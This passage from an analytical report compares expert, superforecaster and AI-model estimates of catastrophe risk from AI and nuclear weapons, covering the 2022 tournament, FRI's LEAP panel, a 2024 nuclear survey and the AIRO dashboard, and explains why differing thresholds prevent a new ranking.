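News could also raise the nuclear estimate. The median participant in the study by Williams and colleagues thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Tripling the nuclear estimate of 0.074% gives 0.22%, which would almost exactly erase AI's lead among the superforecasters who answered the postmortem survey. The study's experts put the chance of such a conflict at 5% and its superforecasters at 1.8%. They considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, with the median expert giving it 25% by 2030, but expected it only to roughly double the risk, which would leave AI ahead. Both multipliers were estimated for nuclear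 catastrophe rather than extinction, so they are rough guides at best.

### Newer forecasts of the same dangers

No one appears to have asked forecasters the tournament's extinction questions again in 2025 or 2026, so the 2022 extinction ranking has not been updated. The nearest repeat is a question about catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put to its LEAP panel, introduced in November 2025. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026. The question used the same threshold as the tournament, the death of at least 10% of the world population. The experts put the chance that AI would cause this at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

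The tournament's AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same dates, and its superforecasters gave 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. The newer panel's long-run figures fall between those of the two groups. Experts have not necessarily become less worried, because FRI recruited different people for the panel and describes the question only as similar to the tournament's.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. AI accounts for about half of both totals. That leaves about 5 percentage points by 2100 for all other causes, so nuclear weapons could match AI only if they made up nearly all of the remainder. Subtracting one median from another is again imprecise, but the panel probably ranked AI first for catastrophe, as the tournament's experts did but its superforecasters did not. The panel was assembled to forecast AI, so it may have paid more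 attention to AI than to other risks.

The main new source on nuclear weapons is a 2024 study by FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, a programme to reduce nuclear risk. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the US public gave 10%. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words, which is a lot of thought for one subject. Tournament participants each had 15 or more questions to answer.

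The superforecasters' 1% in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the 2022 forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing 800 million people by 2050. Williams and colleagues convert this into a yearly risk of 0.063%, or about 1.3% over the twenty years to 2045. The 2024 group gave a lower figure for a catastrophe killing 10 million, which cannot be less likely, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The 2024 group may have included less worried people, or the first months of the war in Ukraine may have raised the 2022 answers. If superforecasters in general had become that much less worried about nuclear war, AI might have overtaken it on their list of catastrophes too, but 41 answers to a different question cannot establish that.

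By contrast, the nuclear experts' forecasts rose. The 2022 forecast of 3.4% by 2050 works out to 0.12% a year, or about 2.4% over twenty years, while the 2024 experts gave 5%. The 2024 forecast used a threshold eighty times lower, which could easily account for the increase.

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which covers the risk that large language models help people cause an epidemic, and measures that might prevent this. It leaves out natural outbreaks and attacks by states that need no help from a chatbot, so even a precise estimate of the LLM risk would not be enough to rank pathogens. Such an estimate would also raise the old problem of whether to count a death under AI or under disease.

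### AI models as forecasters

Since September 2026, FRI has also published forecasts by AI models, on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It combines four leading models by taking their median. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model runs its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short rationale, and FRI repeats the exercise weekly. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these figures from September 10:

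| Catastrophe by | Caused by AI | From any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The models, like the LEAP panel, rank AI as the largest part of the risk by 2050, but their probabilities are two to three times as high. Their estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reported a figure below 5% for 2050 in October, which suggests that the median had already fallen by a point or more within weeks.

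FRI also had the models repeat their forecasts on the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than they had predicted. Each model assumed that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of how capable the best models are, would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast. The forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The change is in the same direction as in the recalculation for the superforecasters, and it is modest because the period is short.

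FRI defends the use of models by pointing out that one matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its own forecasting benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but reports that FRI tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them much worse. FRI staff expected gradual improvement and would not guess how good the models had become. Like the superforecasters' record in 2022, the models' record also comes from questions with answers in the near future. The models were very likely trained on text about the tournament, so their agreement with its AI experts, who gave 12% for 2100, is not independent support.

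### Why the new figures do not make a new ranking

The newest figures for nuclear weapons and AI are not directly comparable. The nuclear figure, 5% by about mid-century, counts any disaster with 10 million deaths, while the AI figure, 2% by about the same date, requires about 800 million. Ranking the hazards by these figures would put nuclear weapons above AI, reversing the order of the tournament's experts.

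| Forecast | What it counts | Date | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022: AI | more than 10% of humanity killed within five years | 2050 | 0.73% (superforecasters), 5% (AI experts) |
| Tournament, 2022: nuclear weapons | the same | 2050 | 1.83% (superforecasters), 3.4% (nuclear experts) |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024: nuclear weapons | at least 10 million deaths | before 2045 | 1% (superforecasters), 5% (experts) |
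| LEAP, 2026: AI | at least 10% of the population killed | 2050 | 2% (experts) |
| AIRO, September 2026: AI | the same | 2050 | 6% (AI models) |

Definitions of catastrophe can differ even more widely. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade-press article from IDM, describes an MIT-led study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.3%. But the MIT study counted anything with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

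The article also cites the tournament as putting the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

Different people answered each of these newer surveys, so using them to rank the hazards would have the same weakness as the tournament's domain-expert column. The surveys also used different thresholds and dates. A new ranking would need one group of people to answer the same questions about every hazard.

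### The questions for 2030

The next large set of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Few of them concern catastrophe directly, and those that do probably won't show which forecasters were more accurate. If humanity survives through 2030, as everyone expected, the AI experts' forecast of a 0.02% chance of extinction by AI and the superforecasters' forecast of 0.0001% will both earn almost perfect scores.

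Superforecasters and domain experts disagreed most sharply about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he does not, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%), so hardly anyone should change their mind. Relying on Bostrom's judgment makes the question simple to resolve but ties the answer to his idea of AGI.

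Other questions measure the effects of AI more gradually. They include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of US output from software and information services, and the number of people in the labour force in the richer OECD countries. The answers will help show whether the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 was as far off as their Olympiad forecast, and so which row of the recalculation is closest to the truth.

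The nuclear and biological questions may be less informative. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the count will not favour either group. A nuclear attack that killed more than 1,000 people would be very strong evidence, but the superforecasters gave it only a 4% chance, and another period without one would barely change the nuclear estimates.

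Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller losses, because such losses are observable and may carry information about larger ones. He says AIRO's forecasts start at losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. FRI repeats them every week, so a record will build up much faster than the tournament's did. FRI also plans to use the 2030 results to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from everyone else. The short-run scores of 2025 could not answer that question, and eight years is only about a tenth of the way from 2022 to 2100.
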